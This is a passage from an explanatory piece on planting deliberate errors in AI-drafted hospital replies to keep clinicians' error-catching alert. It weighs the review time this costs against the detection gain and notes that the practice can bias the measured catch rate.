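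Planting errors can also take a lot of time. In the last of their experiments, Becker and colleagues planted one trial in four, and detection of the letter they planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. If a hospital added drafts with planted errors at that rate, its clinicians would review 333 extra drafts for every 1,000 real ones. With a real error rate of 2%, a gain of 8 percentage points in detection would catch 1.6 more real errors, or one for about every 200 extra drafts. A lower rate of planting would take less time but might have a smaller effect.

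The airport system avoids most of this extra work by changing the image of a bag that the screener has to inspect anyway. A hospital could similarly insert an error into a real draft and, if the clinician missed it, restore the original wording before the reply was sent. The software would have to do this every time, because an error left in the reply could harm the patient.

Whichever method the hospital uses, planting errors may raise the catch rate being measured. If the hospital plants errors for a month and then stops, its clinicians may go back to missing more, and the measured rate would then be too high for later months. If it keeps planting them, the rate describes the pipeline as it now works, but only for the kinds of error planted.
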